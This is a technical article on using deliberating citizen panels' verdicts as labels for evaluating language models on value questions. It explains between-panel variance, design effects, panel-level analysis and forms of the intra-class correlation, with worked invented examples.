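# Using verdicts of deliberating panels as labels for model evaluation: estimating and reporting the variance between panels

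## What a deliberated verdict is and how it becomes a label

A deliberated verdict is the answer that a panel, meaning a group of people, gives to a question after discussing it. Some researchers use these verdicts as labels for evaluating language models. They ask a model the same question and score it by how close its answer is to the panel's. The method suits questions of value, such as when an assistant may break a confidence, because they have no answer key. A panel with different members might have answered differently, so a label taken from one panel carries an uncertainty that is not visible in the label itself.

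### What a panel does

*Exploring public views on assisted dying in England* (Hopkins, Ingram and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberating panel commissioned by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body. The organisers recruited 30 people who broadly mirrored the English population in demographics and in prior attitudes to assisted dying. Over eight weeks in 2024, these jurors attended a webinar and six sessions. They heard expert witnesses, whom the organisers had briefed to present a fair balance of evidence, then deliberated and voted. Of the 28 who voted, 20 wanted the law changed.

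A deliberative poll is a larger event. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the organisers first survey a random sample, then send its members balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts, and answer the original survey again at the end. Samples typically number about 200. Each small group is a panel in the sense used here, although all the groups share one briefing and one set of experts. AI companies already take part in such events. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum, with Meta, Microsoft and Cohere among the partners, at which 503 people in the United States and India deliberated on how AI agents should behave.

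Deliberation is meant to improve on quick answers. The Stanford lab says conventional polls pick up "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants departed from their own usual choice about 10–18% of the time. In the larger of the two experiments, the median response to those pairs took six or seven seconds. These results make a single quick answer an unreliable standard, but the experiments involved no discussion, so they cannot show that discussion would have made answers more consistent.

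Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) justify deliberated verdicts by the procedure that produces them. In *DeliberationBench*, a benchmark built on four American deliberative polls, they argue that people who disagree about the right answer can still accept the process as fair. They also argue that participants learn from deliberating, and that any who change their minds do so for reasons they endorse. They concede that somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing, and that nobody can make that choice from a neutral standpoint.

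A deliberated verdict can still be wrong. Researchers can check answers to factual questions, and discussion does well on these. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, had a live crowd of 5,180 people estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four group estimates was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual first guesses. Reflection and discussion can also change answers to moral questions, but no measurement can establish which answers are nearest the truth. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* reports that the share of utilitarian answers, those that accept a sacrifice to save more people, fell from 52.9% on intuition to 43.7% after reflection and 37.0% after group discussion. Deliberation doesn't always change the overall result. The jury's 20 of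 28 is 71%, close to the 69% and 70% found in two national surveys on assisted dying.

The Stanford lab maintains that the results represent "the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and engagement. If so, a second sample of the same public, run in the same way, should produce similar results. Testing that prediction requires more than one panel.

### One question, from discussion to score

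In an invented example, an AI assistant pays a 78-year-old man's bills and notices four large payments to someone who looks very much like a fraudster. The man has told the assistant to keep his finances private, but he has also named his daughter as his emergency contact. Should the assistant alert her? Answers run from 0 (certainly not) to 10 (certainly).

Ten adults read a two-page briefing and privately write down their answers: 3, 5, 6, 2, 7, 8, 4, 5, 6 and 4, an average of 5.0. A facilitator then leads a ninety-minute discussion. One member used to work in a bank and recalls customers who defended the person robbing them. Another insists that a man of sound mind may waste his own money. Several want the assistant to warn him first, and the briefing leaves open whether it already has. After the discussion, the members privately answer again. In the same order, their answers are 6, 7,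 7, 4, 8, 8, 6, 7, 7 and 5, an average of 6.5. Finally, they vote by show of hands, 8 to 2 for alerting the daughter.

The evaluator takes 6.5 as the reference score and compares the model's answers with it. The model receives the same briefing and question many times, and its answers average 7.0, so its error on this question is 0.5. The evaluator repeats this for every question in the set and reports the average error.

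### Three kinds of verdict

The evaluator could have taken a different label from the same panel. The panel decided to alert the daughter, and its private answers averaged 6.5 after discussion, up 1.5 from before. The assisted-dying jury also provides all three kinds of label. It decided for a change in the law, with 71% of voting jurors in favour. *Assisted dying a movement whose time has come*, a statement from Dignity in Dying, which campaigns for legalisation, reports that 17 of the 28 were in favour at the start, so support rose by three jurors, or 11 percentage points. A finer scale shows more movement, with the number of jurors who strongly agreed rising from 10 to 16.

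A joint decision is the most familiar kind of verdict, and it loses the most information. An 8–2 vote and a 6–4 vote produce the same label, and a model that leans towards alerting the daughter gets full marks against either. Requiring consensus also changes the members' task. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) distinguishes decisions in which a group must reach consensus from those that members make individually under one another's influence. The results of the two can differ. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, had Montréal residents rate street images alone, discuss them, and then record a group rating, and calls the two sets of ratings "linked but non-equivalent". In the live crowd of Navajas and colleagues, the average of revised private estimates was generally more accurate than the average of consensus estimates, though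 this varied with the question.

Answering in private also removes some of the pressure to agree with the group. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, participants judged people's moral character in private and later in public, alongside people the experimenters had planted. They aligned their judgments with those of the planted people 43% of the time. This is a harsher test than a facilitated discussion in which people give reasons, but a show of hands taken before the private answers could still bias them.

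Change in opinion is the verdict to use when an evaluator cares about how a model influences people. Hewitt and colleagues compare the shift in a deliberative poll with the shift among people who discussed the same topic with a model. But the measured change depends heavily on what counts as "before". Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, use a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The change is +2.2 points for the whole process and −0.1 for the final session alone.

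The average of private answers after discussion keeps more detail than the panel's decision and does not depend on a choice of baseline. It is also the simplest to analyze statistically.

### Variance, standard error and confidence interval

Variance measures spread. It is the sum of the numbers' squared distances from their average, divided by one less than the count of numbers. The ten answers to the bills question had a variance of 3.33 before the discussion and 1.61 after it. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the answers: 1.83 points before and 1.27 after. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports the same pattern in real groups, with significantly lower variance in members' private moral ratings after deliberation than before.

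The standard error measures how much a result, such as an average, would vary if the whole study were repeated many times. For the average of ten independent answers, it is the square root of 1.61/10, or 0.40. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. With ten answers, the interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average, from 5.6 to 7.4.

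That interval is wrong for a panel because the recipe assumes ten people who answered independently, and these ten had just spent ninety minutes influencing each other. Their agreement makes the interval narrower but is little evidence of what another panel would have decided. Navajas and colleagues found that after discussion, the variance within groups fell and the variance between the groups' averages rose. They asked about facts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to moral questions, but the mechanism (people in one room hear the same arguments) is hardly limited to factual ones.

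### The variance model

A correct calculation needs a place for the panel. Suppose *K* panels of *m* members each answer *n* questions. The answer of member *i* of panel *k* to question *q* is then a sum of five parts:

y_qki = μ + a_q + b_k + c_qk + e_qki

Here μ is the mean answer over all questions and all the panels the procedure could produce. The other four parts are deviations that average to zero, and each has its own variance. The values in the table are invented, for answers on the 0–10 scale.

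| Part | Symbol | Its variance | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question effect | a_q | σ²_Q | 2.0 |
| Panel effect | b_k | σ²_P | 0.1 |
| Question-by-panel effect | c_qk | σ²_QP | 0.3 |
| Member effect | e_qki | σ²_M | 1.6 |

The question effect, a_q, reflects how panels in general judge a question. Almost any panel would let the assistant report a fire, and few would let it read a diary aloud, so a_q is high for the first question and low for the second. These differences are desirable in an evaluation because a model has to reproduce them.

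The panel effect is a panel's tendency to answer higher or lower than other panels across all its questions. A facilitator who keeps returning to privacy, or one forceful member with strict views, may lower every answer that panel gives.

The question-by-panel effect includes the influence of events specific to one panel's discussion of one question. For example, the former bank employee's story moved the panel on fraud but would not have affected its verdict on a question about diaries. An argument that happens to come up early, or a misreading of the briefing that nobody corrects, also contributes to this effect.

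The member effect is the difference that remains between people who sat through the same discussion. It includes lasting differences of conviction and the day-to-day variation that Boerstler and colleagues measured. The model simplifies here, because a member who is strict on one question tends to be strict on the next. If a panel happens to seat several such people, its strictness will look like an effect of the group rather than of its members.

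Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, present the closest published model to this one, but for annotators who work alone. It splits their labels into parts for the item, the annotator, the occasion, and the annotator's own reading of the item. They fitted a version to 500 language-inference items with four annotators each, and the item accounted for the largest share of the variation in labelling errors. The panel model takes the same approach and adds two terms, b_k and c_qk, which are needed because panel members discuss the items.

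For a verdict that averages *m* private answers, the between-panel variance on one question is

σ²_P + σ²_QP + σ²_M/m

With the invented values and ten members, the variance is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.56, a standard deviation of 0.75. The calculation that treated the ten members as independent gave only 0.40.

### What one panel leaves out

Suppose we knew every component of the 6.5 label. The overall mean is 5.5 and the question effect is +0.4, so panels of this kind would average 5.9 on the bills question. This panel's general tendency added 0.2, the bank employee's story and the rest of the discussion added 0.3, and the chance selection of its members added 0.1. If verdicts are normally distributed around 5.9 with a standard deviation of 0.75, about 95% of panels will give verdicts between 4.4 and 7.4, and roughly one in nine will give a verdict below the midpoint of the scale, on the side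 of not alerting the daughter.

A model's score depends on the label. With a label of 6.5, the model that answered 7.0 has an error of 0.5 and beats a rival that answered 5.5, whose error is 1.0. If the evaluator had happened to recruit a panel that averaged 5.4, the rival would have won with an error of 0.1 against 1.6.

A real evaluator sees only the sum, 6.5. The spread of answers within the panel gives an estimate of σ²_M, here 1.61, but with only one panel there is no second average to compare with the first. Adding more questions, each with its own single panel, does not help, because the labels then vary with both the question and the panel, and the data cannot separate the two. To estimate how another panel would have decided, an evaluator needs at least two panels on the same question. Published results often have the same limitation. The South Korean poll gives Jang and colleagues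 one real outcome to compare their six models with, and the organisers did not release individual records from the later surveys, so outsiders cannot see how far the discussion groups diverged.

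## Choosing the unit of analysis: panels, not participants

An evaluator who holds five panels of twelve on the same question has to decide whether to count the 60 answers or the five panels as the independent observations in the usual formula for a confidence interval. Using 60 gives a narrower interval, but it is correct only if the members' answers are still independent after the discussion.

### How discussion ties answers together

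Two answers are independent when knowing one does not help to predict the other. Strangers recruited at random give nearly independent answers before they meet. After the panel discusses the bills question, a high answer from one member makes high answers from the other nine more likely.

Health researchers meet the same problem when they randomly assign patients to therapy groups or exercise classes. *Individually Randomized Group-Treatment Trials*, guidance from the US National Institutes of Health, warns that the correlation within groups may be negligible at the start and develop during the trial, depending on how often, how long and how intensely people interact. Bauer, Sterba and Hallfors (2008) give several reasons: members may encourage one another, some groups may receive the treatment more faithfully, and some leaders may be better than others. On a panel, the corresponding influences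 are the arguments members hear, the way someone presents the briefing, and the facilitator.

A dominant speaker is a slightly different case. Kenny (2023), in *Understanding Group Effects Using the Co-Partner Design*, contrasts the traditional model, which adds one shared effect to every member's score, with a model in which particular members affect the others. His example is a golf team choosing between two recruits, one of whom praises good shots and doesn't criticise bad ones. Either mechanism makes verdicts vary between panels. The distinction matters to an organiser trying to reduce that variation, because better facilitator training may do little about the effect of a forceful panel member.

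Pressure to agree also moves panel members' judgments closer together. In *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014), a study of discussion groups of nurses, students and homemakers, the average variance within groups fell from 12.49 to 8.79, whether or not the groups reached consensus. The standard deviation between groups rose from 5.40 to 7.63, so the variance between them doubled. Navajas and colleagues found the same pattern in their live crowd and reasoned that people drawn from different groups would be more informative than the same number drawn from one.

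The evidence from well-run deliberation is more reassuring. *Deliberative Distortions* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls and found only faint homogenization. But it defines homogenization as a fall in the standard deviation within a group, so a panel whose members all move up two points scores zero even though it has moved away from the other panels. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary of three randomized experiments in the United States, reports that group opinion influenced individual opinions on only 4 of 34 questions. According to J-PAL, telling moderators to be active or passive made no difference either. These results are good evidence that the correlation can be small, but they don't cover every source of correlation, since two moderators with the same instructions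 can still differ, and so can two discussions that begin from the same opinions.

Examining bodies often rely on one panel of experts to set a pass mark, so they have tested this more directly. In *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014) compared three panels in each of six standard-setting exercises. In four of the six, differences between panels made up a large part of the total error. They conclude that the variability seen in a single panel is best treated as a lower bound on what a replication would show. This result applies only loosely to moral questions, because the panels were setting pass marks, but an evaluator can hardly assume in advance that differences between panels will add little error for a given question.

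### The design effect

The cost of correlation follows from a short calculation. Let each answer to a question have variance σ², and let the answers of any two members of the same panel have correlation ρ, the member correlation. The variance of the sum of *m* answers then has two components. Each answer contributes its own variance, *m*σ² in total. Each answer also varies together with the *m* − 1 others, which adds *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *m*² turns the sum into an average:

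variance of a panel's average = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first factor, σ²/*m*, is the variance of an average over *m* independent people, and the factor in brackets is the design effect. Averaging over *K* panels that had no contact with one another divides the whole expression by *K* without changing the design effect. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent people whose average would be equally precise.

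The invented variances from the bills question illustrate the formula. On a single question, the panel and question-by-panel effects contribute 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and the member effect 1.6, for a total of 2.0. The share between panels is therefore ρ = 0.4/2.0 = 0.2. For a panel of ten, the formula gives (2.0/10) × (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.56, the same between-panel variance found earlier by adding the components.

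Ten panels of 12 would be worth the following numbers of independent people:

| Member correlation | Design effect | Independent people (rounded down) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 120 |
| 0.02 | 1.22 | 98 |
| 0.05 | 1.55 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 3.20 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 18 |
| 1 | 12.00 | 10 |

A low correlation is harmless only in small groups. NIH's *Parallel Group- or Cluster-Randomized Trials*, a companion guide on trials that assign whole groups to treatments, gives the example of a school with 400 pupils and a correlation of 0.05, where the design effect is 20.95. Citizens' juries are smaller than schools but larger than most discussion groups. If the member correlation in the assisted-dying jury were 0.2, its 28 votes would provide about as much information as four independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would provide no more information than 1/0.2 = 5 independent votes.

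The bottom row of the table also describes joint decisions. A panel that delivers one decision gives the evaluator one observation, whether it has twelve members or a hundred. Private votes after discussion provide somewhat more information, because members can still disagree. At a correlation of 0.2, twelve private votes provide as much information as 3.75 independent votes.

### Sixty votes from five panels

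Suppose five panels of 12 discuss the bills question, and each member then votes privately on whether the assistant should alert the daughter. The panels cast 10, 4, 9, 3 and 11 yes votes, for a total of 37 out of 60 (61.7%).

An analyst who treats the 60 voters as independent calculates a standard error of √(0.617 × 0.383/60), or 6.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 49% to 74%. That interval looks like fairly good evidence that a majority of such voters would favour the alert.

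The votes are inconsistent with the assumption behind that interval. If 60 people voted independently, each with a 61.7% chance of voting yes, the number of yes votes in a panel of 12 would average 7.4, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The actual counts differ from that average by 1.6 to 4.4 votes. Chance alone would produce a spread this wide about once in a thousand repetitions.

With the panel as the unit, the analyst has five numbers: 83.3%, 33.3%, 75.0%, 25.0% and 91.7%. Their average is again 61.7%, and their standard deviation is 30.4 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 13.6 points. Because the analyst estimates the spread from only five panels, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, based on the t distribution with four degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of panels). The interval runs from 24% to 99%.

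This interval is about three times as wide as the first. The standard error is 2.2 times as large because the panels differ so much, and the multiplier is 1.4 times as large because there are so few panels. The variance of the average is about 4.7 times what it would be if the votes were independent, so the 60 votes carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The correlation between members of the same panel is about 0.3. A t interval is crude when a limit is as close to the end of the scale as the upper limit of 99% is here. Repeating the calculation on log-odds, which cannot produce a share above 100%, gives 23–93%. Both intervals include 50%, so the five panels don't establish whether most members of such panels would vote yes.

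If the evaluator had collected only majority decisions, the data would be three panels for alerting the daughter and two against. An exact binomial interval for the share of panels that would decide yes runs from 15% to 95%. Five panels therefore provide very little information about this share, which is a different quantity from the average share of yes votes.

### Keeping the individual answers

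Analysts who take the panel as the unit can still keep the members' answers. Hoyle, Georgesen and Webster (2001) reviewed 15 years of research on groups and found that researchers most often handled non-independence by analysing groups as units, even when the data came from individuals and the research question was about individuals. Hoyle and colleagues did not consider this the best strategy.

Hopkins (1982), in *The Unit of Analysis*, shows why it is unnecessary to reduce the data to group averages. He uses a study comparing two teaching methods, with three teachers per method and 25 students per teacher. Treating the 150 students as independent gives an F ratio (the variation between methods divided by the variation expected from chance) of 7.69, which is significant at the 1% level. Analyzing the six class averages gives 1.99, which is not significant. Analyzing the 150 individual scores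 with a random effect for each teacher also gives 1.99, with the same degrees of freedom as the analysis of class averages. In a balanced design, these two correct analyses always agree on the main comparison, and the one with individual scores can also examine, for instance, whether a method works better for some students than for others. With groups of unequal size, the results can differ somewhat.

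A model with a random panel effect gives the same standard error of 13.6 points for the five panels. An evaluator who kept the individual votes can also use it to check whether older members voted differently. In *The Statistical Analysis of Data From Small Groups*, Kenny, Mannetti and colleagues (2002) propose a multilevel model, with separate terms for groups and members, that also allows for mutual influence and negative correlation. Negative correlation is a real possibility for panels because an organiser who gives each panel the same mix of supporters and opponents may make the panels more alike than random seating would. The design effect can then fall below 1.

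Keeping the panel effect in the analysis is safer, even if a test finds no sign of it. Hopkins allows dropping the effect when the test has good power, meaning a good chance of detecting an effect that exists. NIH advises against dropping it, because with few groups the test will often miss a correlation large enough to cause false positives. Five panels leave only four degrees of freedom for estimating the variance between them, so Hopkins's condition will rarely hold.

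The same error can recur at the panel level when each panel answers many questions. Five panels that each judge 20 questions produce 100 verdicts, but these may not be independent, because a strict panel may be strict on all 20 questions. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect for people who label alone. They used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 raters had all judged for safety, and simulated a comparison between a good model and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored that raters recur across conversations and 0.045 when they accounted for it.

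### What the panels are a sample of

Treating panels as random means regarding them as a sample from a larger set of possible panels. Hopkins describes his target population as teachers "like these". Which panels count as "like these" depends on what the organiser kept constant.

| Same for every panel | Different for each panel | What the interval is about |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing and facilitator | Members | Verdicts this facilitator would obtain with this briefing |
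| Briefing | Members and facilitator | Verdicts this briefing would lead to under facilitators of this kind |
| Recruitment rules and question | Members, facilitator and briefing | Verdicts that deliberation on this question would lead to |

Each row describes a legitimate kind of replication, but data collected for the first row do not support a claim that requires the third. If one person facilitates all five panels, that person may influence every verdict without adding to the differences between them. NIH makes the same point about trials in which a single therapist delivers the treatment. A charismatic therapist could produce good results with a useless treatment, and no analysis of the data could separate the therapist's effect from the treatment's. The remedy is to use several therapists or, for panels, several facilitators.

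One facilitator led all five panels in the voting example. Suppose that the influence of facilitators on the yes share has a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of 13.6 points is right for replications with the same facilitator, but for replications with a new one it should be √(13.6² + 10²), or 16.9. Holding 20 panels with the same facilitator instead of five would halve the standard error for the first kind of replication to 6.8. For the second kind it would only fall to 12.1, and adding more panels could not bring it below 10. The variation between facilitators can't be estimated from the five panels, because they all had the same one. If each panel had had its own facilitator, that variation would have been part of the spread between panels, and the ordinary t interval would have included it.

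Briefings are harder to vary because they take more work to write. An evaluator with one briefing can still report a sound interval, provided the claim is about verdicts reached with that briefing. This may be enough for a developer who wants to compare successive versions of a model against a fixed procedure, but it is not enough to support a claim about what the informed public thinks.

Panels must also be independent of one another, and Hopkins gives an example in which groups probably were not. For a second outcome in the same teaching study, the class averages differed by less than chance would predict, with a mean square of 2.6 between teachers against 21.0 between students. An analysis of class averages therefore made the effect of teaching method look highly significant, with an F ratio of 40.8. Hopkins suggests that the teachers may have planned lessons together or swapped materials,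 or that the school had balanced the classes for ability. Panels can also become too similar, for example when facilitators compare notes between sessions or members of different panels have lunch together. The small groups in a deliberative poll share their experts, and they are replications of the small-group discussion but not of the whole event, which has happened only once.

The interval from 24% to 99% is for the average share of yes votes across all panels of the chosen kind, not for the share in a sixth panel. If the average were known more precisely, the interval would be narrower and the sixth panel's share could easily fall outside it, since the first five already range from 25% to 92%.

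### When the panels are of interest in themselves

In some evaluations, the panel is fixed rather than sampled from a larger set of possible panels. A hospital might want to know whether a model reproduces the rulings of the hospital's own ethics committee, or a government might give a citizens' assembly the authority to settle a question. In these cases, what another panel would have decided is irrelevant, so the error of the label should not include between-panel variance.

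Treating the panels as fixed still does not justify going back to the interval for 60 independent people. A standard analysis with the five panels as fixed effects gives an even narrower interval, 51–73%, because it removes all differences between panels from the error. That interval applies to a repetition in which each panel gets new members but affects them in exactly the same way. Nobody could carry out such a repetition, because new members would have a different discussion. If the claim is only about these five panels, the natural report is that 37 of their 60 members voted yes, with no sampling interval. The members might still answer differently on another day, as the participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study did, but measuring that requires asking them again.

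The objection fails when the evaluator uses the label to say something about people who were not on the panel, such as "the public" or "informed adults". For trials in which each group belongs to only one treatment condition, NIH says analysts must treat the groups as random, because treating them as fixed produces too many false positives.

NIH relaxes the rule when the same groups take part in both conditions. Comparing two models against the same panels is similar, but only imperfectly, because a panel that leans high moves the label towards one model and away from the other, and can reverse their ranking, as on the bills question. Claiming that one model would also be closer to the verdicts of new panels therefore still requires random panels.

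Many designs need both fixed and random effects. If an analyst wants to compare the United States and India in the 2025 forum on AI agents, country is a fixed effect, because there is no reason to regard the two as a random draw from all countries. Discussion group is a random effect, because the groups within each country are interchangeable with others that the organisers might have formed there.

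## Computing and reading the two intra-class correlations

The correlation of about 0.3 among members of the five voting panels and the reliability of verdicts across a set of questions are two different intra-class correlations. *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) defines the term as the correlation between two measurements of the same target. For the member correlation, the target is a panel, and the measurements are two members' answers to one question. For panel reliability, the target is a question, and the measurements are two panels' verdicts on it.

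### Two correlations with one name

In the symbols of the variance model, for verdicts that average *m* private answers:

member correlation = (σ²_P + σ²_QP) / (σ²_P + σ²_QP + σ²_M)

panel reliability = σ²_Q / (σ²_Q + σ²_P + σ²_QP + σ²_M/*m*)

Differences between panels raise the member correlation and lower the panel reliability, so an evaluator wants a low member correlation and a high panel reliability. For panels of ten, the invented variances from the bills question give a member correlation of 0.2 and a panel reliability of 0.78. One can also change without the other. In the invented cases below, panels have ten members, and individual answers to any one question have a total variance of 2.0.

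| Variance between questions | Member correlation | Standard deviation of verdicts on one question | Panel reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 0.14 |
| 5.0 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5.0 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The first row could describe a set of closely matched dilemmas on which members of the same panel largely agree but different panels do not. The labels give almost no information about which dilemmas panels in general judge more strictly. Even a model whose answers perfectly tracked the average verdict of all panels would correlate only √0.14, or 0.37, with labels from single panels.

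Neither correlation gives a label's error in scale points. Labels in the second row have a reliability of 0.80, compared with 0.46 in the third, but they vary more than twice as much from panel to panel. An evaluator who scores a model by its distance from the label also needs the standard deviation.

### Estimating the member correlation

The standard estimator comes from analysis of variance, which compares the variation between panels with the variation within them. In the voting example, five panels of 12 cast 10, 4, 9, 3 and 11 yes votes. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0.

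1. The panel averages are 0.833, 0.333, 0.750, 0.250 and 0.917, and their variance is 0.0924. Multiplying by the panel size, 12, gives the between-panel mean square, 1.108.
2. In a panel with *y* yes votes, the squared distances from the panel's average add up to *y*(12 − *y*)/12. The five sums are 1.667, 2.667, 2.250, 2.250 and 0.917, for a total of 9.75. Dividing by 55, which is the 60 votes minus one for each panel, gives the within-panel mean square, 0.177.
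3. On average, the between-panel mean square contains the within-panel variance once and the variance between panels 12 times. The variance between panels is therefore (1.108 − 0.177)/12 = 0.078.
4. The member correlation is 0.078/(0.078 + 0.177) = 0.30.

The estimate of the intra-class correlation is (*B* − *W*)/(*B* + (*m* − 1)*W*), where *B* is the between-panel mean square, *W* is the within-panel mean square, and *m* is the number of votes per panel. Here the estimate is 0.304 and *m* is 12, so the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.304 = 4.3. Comparing the squared standard errors directly gave 4.7 because that calculation used 0.236, the variance of the 60 votes around their own average. The analysis of variance gives a larger total variance, 0.255, because it allows for the error in estimating the average from only five panels.

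Shrout and Fleiss also give a confidence interval based on the ratio of the two mean squares, here 6.25. The interval runs from 0.08 to 0.81, so the design effect could be anywhere from 1.9 to 9.9. These limits are rough for votes because the method assumes normally distributed answers, but five panels are too few for a precise estimate with any method.

Statistical software often prints a second figure under a heading such as "average measures". For these votes it is (*B* − *W*)/*B* = 0.84. It measures how reliably a panel's average separates that panel from the other four, but it is easy to mistake for the reliability of the label. A high value means that the panels really differ, which is a reason to distrust a label from any one of them.

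### Negative estimates

The estimate is negative whenever the panels' averages differ by less than chance would produce. Suppose the same 37 yes votes had been split 7, 8, 7, 8 and 7. The between-panel mean square would be 0.025, the within-panel mean square 0.256, and the correlation −0.08. Shrout and Fleiss's definition still applies because a correlation can be negative, unlike a share of variance. The lowest possible value is −1/(*m* − 1), or −0.09 for panels of 12, which occurs when every panel has the same average.

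Chance alone can often explain a negative estimate. If the true correlation is zero, five panels of 12 will give a negative estimate nearly six times in ten. Balanced recruitment can also make the true correlation negative. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put people into online groups of three, with at least one supporter and one opponent of a policy in each group where possible. If half of such groups have two supporters and half have two opponents, the correlation between members' initial positions is −1/3, because the other members of a supporter's group are more likely than average to be opponents.

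Opposing roles can have the same effect after discussion. An organiser may ask one member to argue for alerting the daughter and another to argue against, or someone may take up the neglected side because the group is leaning the other way. If the two members of every pair finish at 8 and 2, they disagree strongly but every pair's verdict averages 5, and the correlation is −1. In a panel of ten the correlation can't go below −0.11, so even a modest negative value may reflect a strong balancing tendency.

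Evaluators who average estimates over many questions should keep the negative ones, because replacing them with zeros raises the average. When computing a single design effect, replacing a negative estimate with zero is the cautious choice, because the negative value implies a gain in precision that may not be real.

### Panel reliability

Estimating panel reliability requires at least two panels on each question. Shrout and Fleiss illustrate the calculation with four judges who rated the same six targets, and *Intraclass Correlation*, a textbook chapter, reprints their data. The judges correspond to panels and the targets to questions.

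| Question | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The panels largely agree on which questions deserve high answers, but panel 1 averages 7.7 and panel 2 only 2.5. The mean square between questions is *B* = 11.24, and within questions it is *W* = 6.26. Because all four panels answered every question, the analyst can split the variation within questions into a mean square between panels, *J* = 32.49, and a residual, *E* = 1.02. With *K* panels and *n* questions, three formulas are available:

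| Form | Reliability of one panel | Value | Value for the average of four panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*K* − 1)*W*) | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | (*B* − *E*) / (*B* + (*K* − 1)*E* + *K*(*J* − *E*)/*n*) | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Two-way, consistency | (*B* − *E*) / (*B* + (*K* − 1)*E*) | 0.71 | 0.91 |

One dataset therefore yields six values, from 0.17 to 0.91. The one-way form is for a nested design, in which each question has its own panels and the analyst cannot tell whether a harsh verdict reflects a strict panel or chance in that discussion. It tends to give too low a value when applied to crossed data like these. The two-way forms need a crossed design, and the choice between them depends on whether a panel's general strictness matters.

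In an example from the University of Vermont's *Intraclass Correlation*, two people rate the same 15 individuals, and one always gives about five points more. They rank everyone the same way, so their consistency is nearly perfect, but their absolute agreement is poor. An evaluator who measures how many points a model's answer is from the label should report absolute agreement, because a strict panel shifts every label it gives. Consistency is appropriate when the score is a correlation across questions and all the labels come from the same panels, since a constant shift does not change a correlation. Bartko held that consistency is never a proper measure of rater reliability. Shrout and Fleiss call that rule unwarranted and give the counterexample of a fixed set of judges whose ratings are used in a correlation.

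*Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996), a later standard reference, reviews the different forms and how to draw inferences from them. According to MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, it recommends a two-way mixed model in which the people rated are the random factor. For deliberated labels, the questions would be the random factor and the panels would be fixed, which would suit only an evaluator who wants to match those particular panels. Anyone copying the paper's formulas should also consult the correction the journal published the same year.

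Shrout and Fleiss complained in 1979 that researchers often failed to report which form of the intra-class correlation (ICC) they had used. *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017) found that missing details and misunderstandings were still common in health research. A reader of a deliberated benchmark learns very little from "the ICC was 0.7" alone. It could be a member correlation, in which case twelve people's votes would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

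### From one panel to the average of several

The last column of values above follows from the Spearman-Brown formula. Averaging *K* independent panels leaves the variance between questions unchanged and divides everything else by *K*. If *R* is the reliability of one panel, the reliability of the average is

*KR* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*R*)

With *R* = 0.60 and three panels, this is 1.80/2.20 = 0.82. Six panels would raise it to 0.90.

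Shrout and Fleiss advise planners to start from the lower confidence limit for *R*. To reach a reliability of 0.80, an evaluator needs three panels per question if *R* is 0.60 but six if it is 0.40, and a small pilot could easily be compatible with both values of *R*.

The reliability of an average rating does not apply to the individual ratings. Shrout and Fleiss describe a researcher who averaged 30 observers' ratings of interpersonal warmth and correctly reported a reliability of 0.90, but then drew conclusions about single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. Similarly, an evaluator might find in a pilot that the average of three panels per question has a reliability of 0.82, then label the full benchmark with one panel per question, which gives labels with a reliability of 0.60.

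The formula also assumes that the panels' errors are independent. A briefing that slants one question towards privacy shifts all the panels' verdicts on it in the same direction. In the analysis, this shift looks like a real difference between questions and raises the estimated reliability.

### Why reliability depends on the choice of questions

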